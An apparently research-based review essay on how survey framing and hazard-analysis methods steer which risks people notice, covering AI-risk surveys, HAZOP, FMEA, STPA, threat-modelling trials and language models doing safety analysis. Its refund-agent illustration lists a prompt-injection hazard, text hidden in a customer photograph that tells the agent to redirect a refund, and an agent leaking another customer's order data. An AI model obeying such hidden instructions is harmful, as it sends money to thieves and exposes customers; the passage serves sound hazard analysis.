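The question in the last row covers a broader category than extinction and assumes that the advanced AI exists. Both features should raise the answer, but the mean is only 9 per cent. For this question, the researchers divided 100 per cent among five named outcomes, whereas for the others they weighed extinction against alternatives that were not named. Subadditivity may therefore explain part of the gap.

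Questions about dates produced bigger differences. Grace and colleagues gave some researchers fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and asked for the probability that AI would outperform people at every task by then. Others received fixed probabilities and supplied the years. The first group's answers implied a 50 per cent chance within 34 years, and the second group's within 17. The fixed years may have anchored the first group, though the survey can't confirm that. The comparison between the groups still holds, although AI has advanced so fast since 2023 that the forecasts are out of date.

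Examples may have contributed to the largest gap. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every task by 2047, but didn't give the same chance for every occupation until 2116. Before answering about every occupation, researchers had estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had tried to think of a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about a job like surgery might well have led them to give a later date. However, the two questions differed in other ways too. Only the task question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and some respondents may have thought the occupation question was about when employers would actually have replaced the workers.

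Adding an example does not always change people's answers. Grace and colleagues also asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research. Half the respondents saw a definition of this research with four examples, and the other half saw a fifth example, about bias in AI. The two groups' answers did not differ measurably.

### From 1 in 50 to 1 in 30 million

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, found a far larger effect among the public. In a survey described in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), 912 college graduates answering in percentages gave median estimates of 5 per cent for human extinction by 2100 and 2 per cent for extinction caused by AI.

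In a follow-up survey of the same sample, the institute first showed people ten probabilities for comparison, including the chance that a coin lands on tails (1 in 2), that lightning kills a person (1 in 300,000), and that a random American newborn becomes president (1 in 10 million). People then filled in the X in "1 in X". The median was 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The earlier estimate for AI, 2 per cent, was 600,000 times higher.

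Anchoring on numbers such as 300,000 could explain part of the fall, but the institute changed the answer format and added the examples at the same time. The format alone could also matter, because people may rarely consider percentages below 1 but may find "1 in a million" easy to write. To separate the causes, researchers would need two groups answering in percentages and two answering in "1 in X", with only one group in each format seeing the examples. A fifth group could see only examples of common events, such as a die landing on five.

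Estimates of tiny probabilities are also unstable when the format stays the same. *Public opinion about existential risk* reports that two online samples of more than 200 people each answered an identically worded question about extinction. The median was 1 per cent in one sample and 0.00001 per cent in the other, a 100,000-fold difference. The 600,000-fold drop is therefore weaker evidence for an effect of format than it appears.

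Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that AI researchers who write "5 per cent" probably don't mean something far smaller. Someone who believes 0.0001 per cent and wants to give a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many researchers gave answers well above 10 per cent, which are hard to read as misstatements of tiny probabilities. Those who had thought a lot about the effects of advanced AI, and so had more chances to correct themselves, gave similar or somewhat higher estimates.

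The first argument works only if people have a definite number in mind and round it. Tversky and Kahneman's participants mostly had no such number and seem to have built one from whatever they were shown. The last argument is open to another reading, because people who already find AI dangerous are more likely to spend time thinking about it. Grace's stronger point is that nobody has shown the "1 in X" answers to be more reliable than the percentages. Running a version of the institute's experiment on AI researchers would settle the matter.

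More recent surveys have not done this. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people at a Harvard event answered a version of the AI Impacts question by choosing a range. Their median answer was 40 to 60 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the researchers who typed in a number. But the audience had chosen to attend an event on AI risk, the wording was slightly different, and the surveys were more than two years apart, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the ranges.

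The Forecasting Research Institute gave its expert panel three scenarios, of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and reported that experts gave the slow one a 28 per cent chance. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objects to this framing, and its author suspects an anchoring effect because even the slow scenario involves a great deal of progress. Experts who expected less than that had no slower scenario to choose. The suspicion is reasonable, but testing it would require giving a second group a fourth, slower scenario.

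### Risks that are not on the list

All these results concern how large a risk seems once somebody has asked about it. The Forecasting Research Institute says in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that people mostly treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but give it too much weight once a question makes them think about it. Merely listing a risk could therefore lead people to overestimate it, whatever the wording.

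Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the framing of the extinction question in the AI Impacts survey, and reports the complaint that a focus on speculative scenarios distracts from present problems such as discrimination and loss of privacy. The survey did ask about some of these. When 1,345 of the researchers rated eleven possible scenarios, 86 per cent found the spread of false information substantially or extremely concerning, the highest share for any scenario.

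In the 2025 journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues add that only 115 people, about 9 per cent, used the "other" option to add a scenario of their own. Three quarters of them rated their addition a substantial or extreme concern, so the list left out some researchers' serious worries. The other 91 per cent may have found the list complete, been in a hurry, or failed to think of anything else with eleven scenarios in front of them. Distinguishing these explanations would have required a group that named its concerns without seeing the list.

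Some surveys do let people name risks in their own words. Rethink Priorities (2024) asked 1,452 British adults to name the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, and sorted the answers into categories afterwards. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) comes closer to testing whether a survey steers its respondents, because it randomly assigned people to two formats. Some read about a use of generative AI and described something that could go wrong, while others read about the same use together with a failure and judged how likely that failure was. This design can reveal failures that people consider likely when shown them but seldom think of on their own, but not whether seeing one failure makes people overlook another, because the people who saw a failure rated it instead of naming their own.

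None of these surveys tests whether a list stops experts from naming risks that are not on it. The next survey could easily include a direct test. Half the experts would name the risks that worry them before seeing any list, and the other half would do so after rating the risks on one. The researchers would then compare how many risks missing from the list each group named.

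## Different hazard analysis methods applied to the same system

Safety researchers outside AI have come closer to directly testing whether the choice of method steers which hazards analysts notice. They give teams different methods for analysing the same system and compare the hazards each team records. These trials are scarce and mostly small because each team needs several people for several hours. Only some can separate the effect of the method from the effect of the people who used it.

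### Two workshops at a warfarin clinic

Patients who take warfarin, a drug that reduces clotting, need a blood test every six to eight weeks so that someone can adjust the dose. In part of London, pharmacists do this in community clinics. In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) held two workshops on the same day to examine the risks of this service. Each workshop had three pharmacists, an administrative assistant and a software developer. Nobody attended both, and nobody had used hazard analysis methods like these before. The same facilitators ran both workshops, and both groups worked from the same diagram, which divided the service into seven stages, from obtaining the list of patients to concluding the appointment.

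The first group used SWIFT and asked questions such as what would happen if nobody obtained the patient list. The second group used the healthcare form of FMEA, applied it to the steps of the work instead of to components, and rated every failure for likelihood and severity on scales from 1 to 5.

Two of the researchers then looked for each group's risks in the other group's list:

| Group | Risks recorded | Full match in the other list | Partial match | No match |
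|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWIFT | 61 | 17 | 11 | 33 |
| Healthcare FMEA | 72 | 16 | 14 | 42 |

The two lists have different numbers of full matches because one entry could match two in the other list. For example, the SWIFT group wrote that a patient might be unaware of an invitation, while the FMEA group made separate entries for invitations from the hospital and from the community clinic. Partial matches were looser, such as "unaware of patient transport needs" in one list and a failure to identify any special requirement in the other. Even with partial matches included, fewer than half the entries in either list had a counterpart in the other.

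Deciding whether two risks are the same takes judgement. When the two researchers first compared the lists independently, their agreement had a kappa of 0.48, where 0 is the agreement expected from chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They then added the category of partial matches and settled their disagreements by discussion. Another pair of researchers might have arrived at somewhat different counts, but they would very probably still have found large differences between the lists. For scheduling appointments, one group recorded 5 risks and the other 13, with no full matches. The lists agreed best on measuring how fast the blood clots, where each group recorded 5 risks and 4 of them matched.

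The groups also disagreed about what mattered most. The FMEA group gave its highest risk rating to 12 of the failures it wanted to pursue. None of these had a full match in the SWIFT list, and 7, including writing down the wrong dose, had no match at all. The SWIFT group identified three risks as especially important. The FMEA group had recorded two of them but had not rated them high, and it had only a few scattered entries related to the third, a failed or delayed referral.

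Potts and colleagues argue that both methods are supposed to find all the significant risks, so if the results differ this much, at least one method has failed. That follows, but it doesn't show that the methods caused the difference, because the groups differed in other ways too. The SWIFT workshop took two hours and the FMEA workshop six, including lunch. The SWIFT group recorded 16 risks for the first stage, twice as many as the FMEA group, but only 5 for the last stage, where the FMEA group recorded 12. The SWIFT group may have run out of time, and nine of the ten participants said they needed more. The two groups also had different members, and each method had only one session. The facilitators had heard the first group's answers before they met the second, but if this had any effect, it probably made the lists more alike.

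### What both groups left out

Potts and colleagues compared the workshop lists with the service's existing records of its risks, including incident investigations, staff interviews and governance board minutes. The comparison was informal, and they did not count matches. Poor communication with other health services, particularly family doctors, was a central problem in the records but hardly featured in either list. Neither group mentioned hygiene or needle safety, although the clinics take blood, and neither mentioned that a patient's paper and electronic records might disagree.

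The diagram explains part of this. It covered only the work that the service controlled directly, while the incident investigations and interviews suggested that the most serious risks arose when patients moved between services. It also showed the work as a series of tasks, which left no obvious place for the machine that measures clotting or the room where the clinic meets. Both groups therefore had the same gaps, whichever method they used, and the researchers could not have found these gaps by comparing only the two workshops.

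The FMEA group did discuss whether patients understand their treatment, which earlier safety work had identified as a central issue. But the topic did not fit the structure of the method, so the group "parked" it, and the final results included only a narrower entry about making sure that a patient understands a new dose. The structure of the method seems to have kept a hazard off the list after people had noticed it. We know about the discussion only because two researchers were in the room taking notes, and someone who saw only the finished table would have concluded that the group never thought of the problem.

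### Two groups with the same method

People can list different risks even when they follow the same procedure. Potts and colleagues describe an earlier trial in which Shebl and colleagues asked two groups to apply FMEA to the same healthcare process. The groups mapped the process in similar ways, but only a few risks appeared in both lists, and the groups rated the severity of those risks differently. The mismatch at the warfarin clinic might therefore have been about as large if both groups had used FMEA.

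Separating the two explanations requires several groups per method. If pairs of groups share 45 per cent of their risks on average whether they use the same method or different ones, the choice of method has no visible effect on which risks people find. If groups using the same method share 70 per cent and groups using different methods share 45 per cent, the method probably accounts for much of the 25-point difference. Potts and colleagues measured the overlap between methods, and Shebl and colleagues measured the overlap within one, but they studied different processes with different people, so subtracting one result from the other would not isolate the effect of the method.

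Potts and colleagues respond that structured methods are meant to make an analysis depend less on who takes part, so a method has failed if different participants don't produce largely similar results. This is a fair criticism of the methods, and it supports their advice not to rely on a single workshop. But the reason the results differ still matters when choosing cues for a second team. The second team should use different cues if the first set made people miss hazards, but the same cues would help just as much if people simply vary.

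Industry comparisons can have the same weakness. *Comparing PHA Review Techniques* (2012), a conference paper from the oil and gas industry, compares the results of real HAZOP reviews with those of a "cold eyes" what-if examination. If "cold eyes" means that newcomers did the examination, any extra hazards they found could be due to the what-if questions or to their fresh perspective.

### Fault trees, FMEA and STPA with the groups rotated

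Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, dealt with differences between groups by having every group use every method. They randomly divided 21 engineering and computing students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group analysed three systems: a train door controller, anti-lock brakes, and a system that warns pilots of a possible collision. Each group used fault trees for one system, FMEA for another and STPA for the third, in a different order from the other groups. A strong group or an easy system therefore contributed once to the results of every method.

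The students had two hours of training in the method before each task, then up to two hours for the analysis. At the end, the group agreed on a single list of software safety requirements, which are things the software must or must not do to keep the system safe. Requirements differ from hazards, since a group might recognise one hazard and derive four requirements from it, or none.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner scored the lists on "recall", each method's share of all the requirements reported for a system, and on "coverage", the share of all the types of requirement. The types included missing input, wrong output and missing feedback. These are the averages over the three systems:

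| Method | Recall | Coverage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault trees | 23.1% | 40.0% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 32.6% | 63.3% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44.3% | 70.0% | 116 minutes |

All three differences in effectiveness were statistically significant. However, the calculation used nine group reports, three for each method, so the results are less reliable than one might expect from the number of students.

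The recall figures also mean less than the name implies, because they add up to exactly 100 per cent. The sum would be higher if the groups had found some of the same requirements and the total had counted each of those once. So either no two groups listed the same requirement, which is hard to believe when all three studied the doors of one train, or the total includes duplicates. If it includes duplicates, "recall" measures how long each list was compared with the others. The STPA groups wrote the longest lists, but the figures can't show whether those lists contained what the other groups found.

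Extra time accounts for some of the STPA groups' advantage. On average, they listed about 36 per cent more requirements than the FMEA groups and took 23 per cent longer. They listed 92 per cent more than the fault tree groups and took 32 per cent longer, a lead that is harder to explain by extra time. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner nevertheless rank STPA as the least efficient method, because they measure efficiency only by the time a group took.

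Coverage comes closer to measuring what each method leads people to miss. Even with STPA, groups missed 30 per cent of the types of requirement on average. If the total consists of the types that at least one group reported, as the formula suggests, then students using fault trees or FMEA found some types that students using STPA overlooked, but the averages do not show which ones. The measure may also favour STPA. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner took the types partly from a NASA guidebook and partly from a classification of control flaws by Nancy Leveson, the engineer who developed STPA. Because STPA has people ask questions about control, it is likely to help them find the types based on control flaws.

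Abdulkhaleq and Wagner summarise a study in which Leveson and colleagues compared an STPA analysis of an aircraft's wheel brakes with one that followed aviation's standard safety assessment process. The STPA analysis included hazards that the standard process had left out, particularly ones involving software, human factors and operations. This is plausible, since the standard process relies heavily on fault trees and FMEA, which start from failures. But the comparison is a single worked example from the people who developed STPA.

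### Threats that no team reported

The largest trial comes from computer security, where people look for ways an attacker could harm a system. This is called threat modelling, and it works much like hazard analysis. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University compared three methods with more than 250 students, returning practitioners and professionals. Mead (2018), in *Adventures in Threat Modeling*, reports results from 13 teams using STRIDE, 23 using Security Cards and 17 using Persona non Grata. The test systems were a drone and an aircraft maintenance app. Each team learned one method and applied it to one system, then learned a second method and applied it to the other system.

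The three methods give analysts very different cues. In STRIDE, analysts draw how data flows through a system and check each part against six types of threat, such as tampering with data and denial of service. In Security Cards, a team sorts and discusses 42 cards in four sets, which cover human impact and attackers' motivations, resources and methods. Each set has a catch-all card for unusual possibilities. In Persona non Grata, analysts invent an attacker, such as an embittered former contractor, and work out what that person wants and could do.

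The institute compared the teams' reports with a set of threats drawn up by professionals. Teams did not typically report a majority of the valid threats with any of the methods. Teams using Persona non Grata consistently reported the same limited range of threats. Teams using Security Cards together found almost every type, but each team found only some of them, and these varied widely from team to team. In *Cyber Threat Modeling* (2016), a post on the institute's blog, Mead and a co-author add that STRIDE results were inconsistent and seemed to depend more on the team's background and experience.

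These results support both explanations for the mismatch at the warfarin clinic. People clearly matter, since teams using the same method differed a good deal. The method mattered too, since the teams using Persona non Grata varied less than the others. They agreed closely with one another and missed the same things, as one would expect if a method strongly steers analysts.

Mead also reports that teams using some of the methods never found certain types of threat. This is the best evidence in any of these trials for a blind spot rather than bad luck, but its strength depends on how easy the threats were to find. Suppose a team has a one-in-five chance of noticing a threat whatever method it uses. The chance that 17 independent teams would all miss it is 0.8 to the power of 17, or about 2 per cent. If only one team in twenty would notice it, the chance that all 17 miss it rises to 42 per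 cent. The number of teams also weakens one finding in favour of Security Cards. That method had 23 teams and STRIDE had 13, so Security Cards users had more chances to find each type of threat at least once.

Every team in these results used a method, so the comparison shows what people find with one set of cues and not with another. It does not show that a team that invented attackers would have noticed the threats it missed if it had worked without a method.

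Using the professionals' set as the standard created a further difficulty, because Security Cards led to many reports outside it. *Threat Modeling* (Shevchenko, Chick and colleagues, 2018), a summary of threat modelling methods from the same institute, counts these reports as false positives. Mead more cautiously allows that some may have been "just unusual". Security Cards is meant to help people think of unusual attacks. If it led a team to a real threat that the professionals had not considered, the scoring would have counted it as a mistake.

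STRIDE's users seem to make the opposite kind of error. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen had 57 students in their final master's year use STRIDE. According to Shevchenko and colleagues, the students reported few false threats but overlooked a fairly large share of the real ones. The institute's blog post suggests that false threats were few because the checklist constrains its users. The same constraint could make them overlook real threats, but a study of one method can't establish that.

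### Looking for one kind of fault

Displacement is easiest to test when each person has cues for only one class of problem, because researchers can then check whether that person finds fewer problems of other classes. Software engineers have done this with requirements documents, which describe what a program should do. Reviewers look for faults in the document, such as a missing function or contradictory statements.

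In *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) tested 48 graduate students in teams of three. Some teams had a checklist of detailed questions about every class of fault. In other teams, each student had a "scenario", a step-by-step procedure for finding one class of fault, such as inconsistent data types, and teammates had scenarios for other classes. The remaining teams searched "ad hoc", in whatever way they liked. The requirements documents described a water-level monitor (42 known faults) and a car's cruise control (26). The researchers identified these faults by inspecting the documents themselves and had not planted any.

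Teams with scenarios found a larger share of the faults than the other teams. As expected, students were better at finding the faults that their own scenario targeted. They were no worse than the other students at finding the rest, so a narrow set of cues helped them find one class of fault without measurably reducing how many of the others they found.

Students who had the checklist found no more faults than students who searched ad hoc. However, all the students received a taxonomy with headings such as missing functionality and ambiguous information. The experiment therefore compares headings alone with headings plus detailed questions, and it does not show whether the headings themselves helped or hindered.

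Porter and Votta, in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies, a telecommunications company. The professionals' detection rates differed somewhat from the students', but scenarios again produced the highest rates, and the checklist was again no better than ad hoc reading. One weakness of the design is that teams that used scenarios in the first round had to keep using them in the second, because Porter and Votta feared that people could not put the procedure out of their minds. They acknowledge that they cannot rule out that the teams that used only scenarios were more able to begin with.

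Lanubile and Visaggio (1997), in *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques*, used the original materials in Italy but found no evidence that scenarios improved performance. Lanubile and Calefato (2004), in *Assessing the Impact of Active Guidance for Defect Detection*, compared scenarios with short checklists in an experiment with 43 graduate students. The checklists were written for the same perspectives as the scenarios, so only the step-by-step guidance differed. They found no evidence that the guidance affected how many faults the students detected or how quickly, and the students preferred the checklists.

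A related approach gives each reviewer a role, such as user, designer or tester, in the hope that different roles will find different faults. Regnell and colleagues tested this in *Are the Perspectives Really Different?* and found no significant difference between the roles in how many faults people found or which ones. If that is right, assigning a role steers reviewers very little, and displacement is not much of a concern.

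The same may not hold for hazard analysis. Faults in a requirements document are on the page, so a reviewer who is checking data types may notice a missing function while reading, whereas analysts have to imagine a hazard that nobody has written down. This may explain why the cues had so little effect on which faults reviewers found, while teams that invented attackers kept returning to the same few kinds of threat. But the two sets of experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this. A better test would be to give some teams cues for only one class of hazard, give others no cues, and count how many hazards of the remaining classes each team finds in the same system.

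## Guidewords and control-based questions applied to AI systems

Engineers specify in advance how a train door or an anti-lock brake should behave, but a machine learning system learns its behaviour from data. A fault can therefore start with a mislabelled training photograph, months before anyone switches the system on. A team that applies "no" and "reverse" to a diagram of the finished product has little reason to consider the training data. Engineers have adapted HAZOP and STPA to AI for this reason, partly by writing new guidewords and questions and partly by changing what analysts apply them to.

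### Guidewords for an underwater robot

In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022) adapted HAZOP to systems with machine learning components. They call the method HILLS and illustrate it with an underwater robot that uses camera images to find and steer into a dock.

In HILLS, a node can be a piece of equipment, a part of the neural network or a stage in the model's development, such as labelling the training images. Analysts work through three levels: the whole system, the development process and the inside of the model. At each node they combine guidewords with attributes, which serve the same purpose as flow and pressure in a conventional HAZOP.

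At the system level, combining "no" with "action" identifies a failure in which the robot does nothing while the current pushes it off course, perhaps because the camera has stopped sending data. The robot might also mistake one object for another, but nothing at this level explains why. At the development level, combining "wrong" with "label" identifies one possible cause, which is that someone mislabelled the images. Qi and colleagues call the resulting loss of accuracy a latent hazard, because it can't damage anything until it affects the robot's movements. Inside the model, combining "wrong" with "extracting" identifies another, a badly configured layer that discards part of the image.

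HILLS gives some old guidewords new meanings. "Less", which once meant too little water, now means too little data. It also adds "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "incapable" (for data that nobody can label) and "perturbed" (for data that an attacker has altered). "Perturbed" is probably the most useful addition, because "other than" could lead an analyst to altered data but doesn't suggest that somebody altered it on purpose. "Wrong" is so broad that it overlaps with most of the others. Qi and colleagues accept that the choice of guidewords is subjective and that experts may reach the same cause through different words.

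The new nodes may matter more than the new guidewords. A team with a node called "labelling" could think of mislabelled images by applying the standard guideword "other than" to "label". If the team had only a diagram of the robot, it would have no label to apply any guideword to, including the new ones. The warfarin workshops had the same problem because their diagram left out other health services. The robot example can't show whether the nodes or the guidewords matter more, because no second team used ordinary HAZOP for comparison.

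HILLS also saves work by letting a team skip analysing the inside of the model once it has found and dealt with all the hazards at the higher levels. However, no team can know that it has found them all.

### How PHASE changes the four steps of STPA

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) adapted STPA into a guideline called PHASE, which they developed by analysing three systems: a model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, an algorithm that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. PHASE keeps STPA's four steps but widens what analysts consider in each.

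When listing losses, the first step, STPA analysts have traditionally concentrated on deaths, injuries and damage to property or the environment. PHASE adds poor performance and social harms, such as a loss of privacy or creative diversity. To find the social harms, analysts consult a taxonomy by Shelby and colleagues with five categories: representational harms (such as demeaning stereotypes), allocative harms (unfair denial of opportunities or resources), quality-of-service harms (a product that works worse for some people), interpersonal harms and social system harms.

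The second step is the control diagram, in which the same component can have different roles. For example, a sepsis warning is advice if doctors may ignore it, but it controls them if the hospital requires them to act on it. For the third step, PHASE has question templates for the four kinds of unsafe control action, such as "Under what conditions would providing this [control action] lead to [hazard]?"

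The fourth step of PHASE adds scenarios in which the system's capabilities change. A company might retrain a model, update it or put it to a new use without changing the safeguards. Analysts using traditional STPA have less reason to consider such changes, because engineers have mostly applied it to systems with fixed capabilities.

PHASE therefore puts a harm taxonomy inside STPA, so a harm the taxonomy leaves out can be missing from the whole analysis. Analysts link each unsafe action to a hazard and each hazard to a loss, so they can't link anything to a harm that isn't listed as a loss. The guideline also advises against listing more than ten losses. Rismani and colleagues argue that writing the losses down first at least lets others see and challenge an omission. That works only if someone else thinks of the missing loss. Rismani and colleagues refined the guideline by teaching it to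 graduate students. This tested whether the students could follow it, but not whether it changed what they found.

### Three FMEAs and three STPAs of image generators

In an earlier study, *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied unmodified FMEA and STPA to text-to-image models. They used each method to analyse three stages: preparing the training data, combining the image model with filters for adult content, and using the finished tool to plan a video. They drew on interviews with eight developers and evaluators and workshops with 15 artists.

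| Stage | FMEA: failure modes | STPA: unsafe control actions | Example from the FMEA | Example from the STPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the data | 22 | 22 | A filter lets some sensitive data through | One team sends another its filtering requirements too late |
| Combining the models | 14 | 16 | A filter misses Arabic written in Latin letters | New filters are not ready for the launch |
| Using the tool | 11 | 9 | The artist can't write requests in their own language | The client tells the film-maker too late what the video needs |

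FMEA and STPA each produced 47 entries in total, but these totals are weak evidence of how well either method works because they depend on which parts were analysed. The FMEA of the finished tool covered only three of the artist's seven steps, and the STPA of data preparation covered only four of six control actions.

The FMEA entries mostly describe a step or component that does its job badly. The STPA entries include such faults, but also delays and misunderstandings between people. In the step that combines the models, for example, the STPA found that the product team never saw the results from the filter that checks finished images. Both methods uncovered a less obvious problem in data preparation, where a filter meant to remove foreign words could also remove new English words, many of which come from marginalised groups.

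One lead analyst did all six analyses, spending 10 to 12 hours on each, and colleagues commented on drafts. The analyst could easily have carried hazards from one analysis into another, so the two methods' results probably overlap more than they would have with separate analysts. Some of the differences may reflect what the analyst expected each method to be good at.

Rismani and colleagues conclude that these methods can reveal social and ethical risks unmodified. Twelve of the 22 failure modes in data preparation had clear social or ethical implications. But the artists had seen a taxonomy of social harms before they discussed what worried them, and the workshops informed both methods. Some of the social risks may therefore have come from the taxonomy.

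### An illustration: an AI agent that handles refunds

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds. The agent reads a customer's message, checks the order, then pays up to £200, refuses, or passes the case to staff. For damaged goods, it requires a photograph of the damage. A reviewer checks a sample of cases each week and can suspend the agent.

A HAZOP team begins with the intent, which is to pay customers who send a valid photograph the price of the item, once, within a day. It then applies five guidewords to the payment:

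| Guideword | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No refund | The agent fails to see the damage in a valid photograph | The customer loses money |
| More | Double refund | The customer writes again while the first payment is pending | The shop loses money |
| Late | Refund after a week | The agent keeps asking for details it already has | The customer can't afford a replacement |
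| As well as | Refund plus private data | The agent quotes someone else's order in its reply | Another customer's address leaks |
| Other than | Refund to the wrong account | Text hidden in the photograph tells the agent to change the account | A thief gets the money |

An STPA team, whose losses are money and private data, examines the commands that people and software give, including the reviewer's:

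| Kind of unsafe control action | The agent pays a refund | The reviewer suspends the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The agent refuses a valid claim | The reviewer leaves the agent running while it pays false claims |
| Given when unsafe | The agent pays a claim that staff have already paid | The reviewer suspends the agent when nobody else can handle refunds |
| Too early or too late | The agent pays before a fraud check has finished | The reviewer acts only after hundreds of false payments |
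| Stops too soon or lasts too long | Not applicable, since a payment is a single act | The reviewer lets the agent restart before engineers have fixed the fault |

The team then asks why the reviewer might leave the agent running. One possible reason is that the weekly report shows how fast the agent closes cases but not how many false claims it pays. Using PHASE, the team might also ask what happens if the shop raises the limit to £2,000 and the reviewer still checks the same number of cases.

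An analyst using the five categories from Shelby and colleagues might list quite different problems. The agent might talk down to customers with foreign names (representational) or refuse valid claims from poor districts more often (allocative). Blind customers may be unable to take the photograph it requires (quality of service). A customer's abusive former partner might use it to find the customer's new address (interpersonal). If every shop used such an agent, people might lose any practical way to complain to a person (social system).

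The blind customer's problem is the easiest one to miss with guidewords, because the agent works exactly as the shop intended. It asks for a photograph, doesn't get one and refuses the refund. Since nothing deviates from the intent, the HAZOP team can work through all five guidewords without noticing her. If the team had written the intent as "pay every customer whose goods arrive damaged", the deviation "no refund" would have revealed her problem. The team's findings therefore depend on how it words the intent before applying the guidewords.

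The STPA team might record the customer's case as a refund not given when needed. But the team listed only money and private data as losses, so it could easily treat her as someone who lost £40 and overlook the unfair treatment of disabled people. If that unfairness were a listed loss, the team could find the hazard even though every part of the system works.

Analysts using the taxonomy find her quickly, but it gives them little help in finding the double refund. None of the five headings clearly covers a shop that loses money, and none prompts an analyst to ask what happens when a customer writes twice. A HAZOP team would probably find the double refund within minutes. STPA is the easiest way to find the agent that restarts too soon, because its control diagram includes the reviewer. A HAZOP team that studied only the payment would probably miss the early restart.

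A good analyst could find any of these hazards with any of the three lists. Measuring how often real teams would miss them requires trials.

### Changing the cues in a language model's prompt

Unlike a human team, a language model can analyse a system with a list of guidewords and then again with no memory of the list, as long as each run starts afresh. Researchers can repeat the analysis hundreds of times, changing only the guidewords, to measure directly how they affect which hazards the analysis identifies, at least when a model does it.

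In an early attempt to use ChatGPT, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023, *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*) asked it for unsafe versions of 38 control actions from a system that manages electricity demand. They tried three prompts. The first was a plain question. The second followed general advice on writing prompts, such as giving the model a role. The third was specific to STPA and named the types of unsafe control action, then asked for the context and the related hazard.

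ChatGPT's share of correct answers was about 9 percentage points higher with the STPA prompt than with the plain question, and 6 points higher than with the general advice. But ChatGPT correctly identified an average of 1.5 fewer unsafe actions per control action with the STPA prompt than with the general advice. Qi and colleagues suspect that the narrower prompt made it more conservative. Students who used the STRIDE threat list similarly reported few false threats but overlooked many real ones. However, the prompts differed in more than their categories, and the totals don't show which unsafe actions ChatGPT no longer found.

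Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, controlled the procedure more tightly, using software that creates a slot for every combination of controller, control action and kind of unsafe action. The model must fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply. The model therefore can't skip a cue, but it can still leave a control action out of the diagram.

They had two older OpenAI models analyse the software itself, and varied the list of principles in the prompt. The longest list had 21 principles for doing the analysis and eight for governing the tool, such as keeping a log of every call to the model. Over three runs, the average number of unsafe actions fell from 143 with no principles to 97 with the full list. The models either drew smaller control diagrams or marked more slots as not applicable. Most of the other differences between lists were no larger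 than the random variation between runs.

Naming a problem in the prompt did not make it appear more often. The analyses covered an average of 4.7 of the eight governance themes when the prompt had no principles, and 3.0 when it spelled out all eight. Tetteh and colleagues measured this by searching for keywords, so they may have missed themes the models expressed in other words. In an earlier, less controlled run, coverage had risen to all eight themes with the full list, but the increase did not recur when they repeated the test. Anyone who compares two lists with one run of each could be misled in the same way.

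The choice of model made a bigger difference than the choice of principles. Five models used the same full list of principles to analyse emergency braking, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system, and their averages ranged from 45 to 183 unsafe actions per system.

Both experiments show that the wording of a prompt can change how much a model produces. They provide less evidence about whether a particular guideword makes it overlook a particular hazard. To test this on the refund agent, researchers could run one model 100 times with no cues, 100 times with the five guidewords and 100 times with the harm taxonomy. Experts would then sort the hazards without knowing which prompt had produced each one. If the blind customer appeared in 60 runs without cues and 20 with the guidewords, the guidewords would be making that model overlook her more often. The result might not hold for people,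 who get tired and bring memories of their own work.

### How the models compare with experts

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave four models the same piping diagram and compared their worksheets with one that experts had prepared. All four scored above 86 per cent for similarity, but only 19 to 37 per cent of their scenarios were valid. HAZOP worksheets use much the same vocabulary, so a model can presumably write one that resembles an expert's but is wrong about the plant. Gemini produced the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet, but even at the highest validity rate only about 13 of those would have been valid. The models also listed far more procedures than other kinds of safeguard.

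STPA adds a difficulty because each step depends on the one before. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) found in *Large language models powered system safety assessment* that ChatGPT and Gemini, working alone, failed to build on their own earlier answers. Human guidance seems to help. In the study by Qi and colleagues, ChatGPT missed some of the unsafe actions experts had identified when it did the whole analysis in one go, though it also added new ones. When experts took it through the analysis step by step, it found everything in the published human analyses and more. Results were best when experts also checked each answer, but this took the most time and skill.

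The largest comparison, *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tested nine models on car hazard cases drawn from 3,000 that safety engineers had analyzed for industry. In every case, the car malfunctions by producing drive force that nobody requested. Given circumstances such as the road, weather and speed, the model has to describe what could happen, identify the people at risk and rate the danger.

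With three worked examples in the prompt, all nine models scored at least 0.95 out of 1 for naming the people at risk, but none scored above 0.20 for the chain of events. They also rated danger poorly. Asking them to reason step by step raised the share of cases they wrongly rated as needing no special safety level from 15 to 41 per cent.

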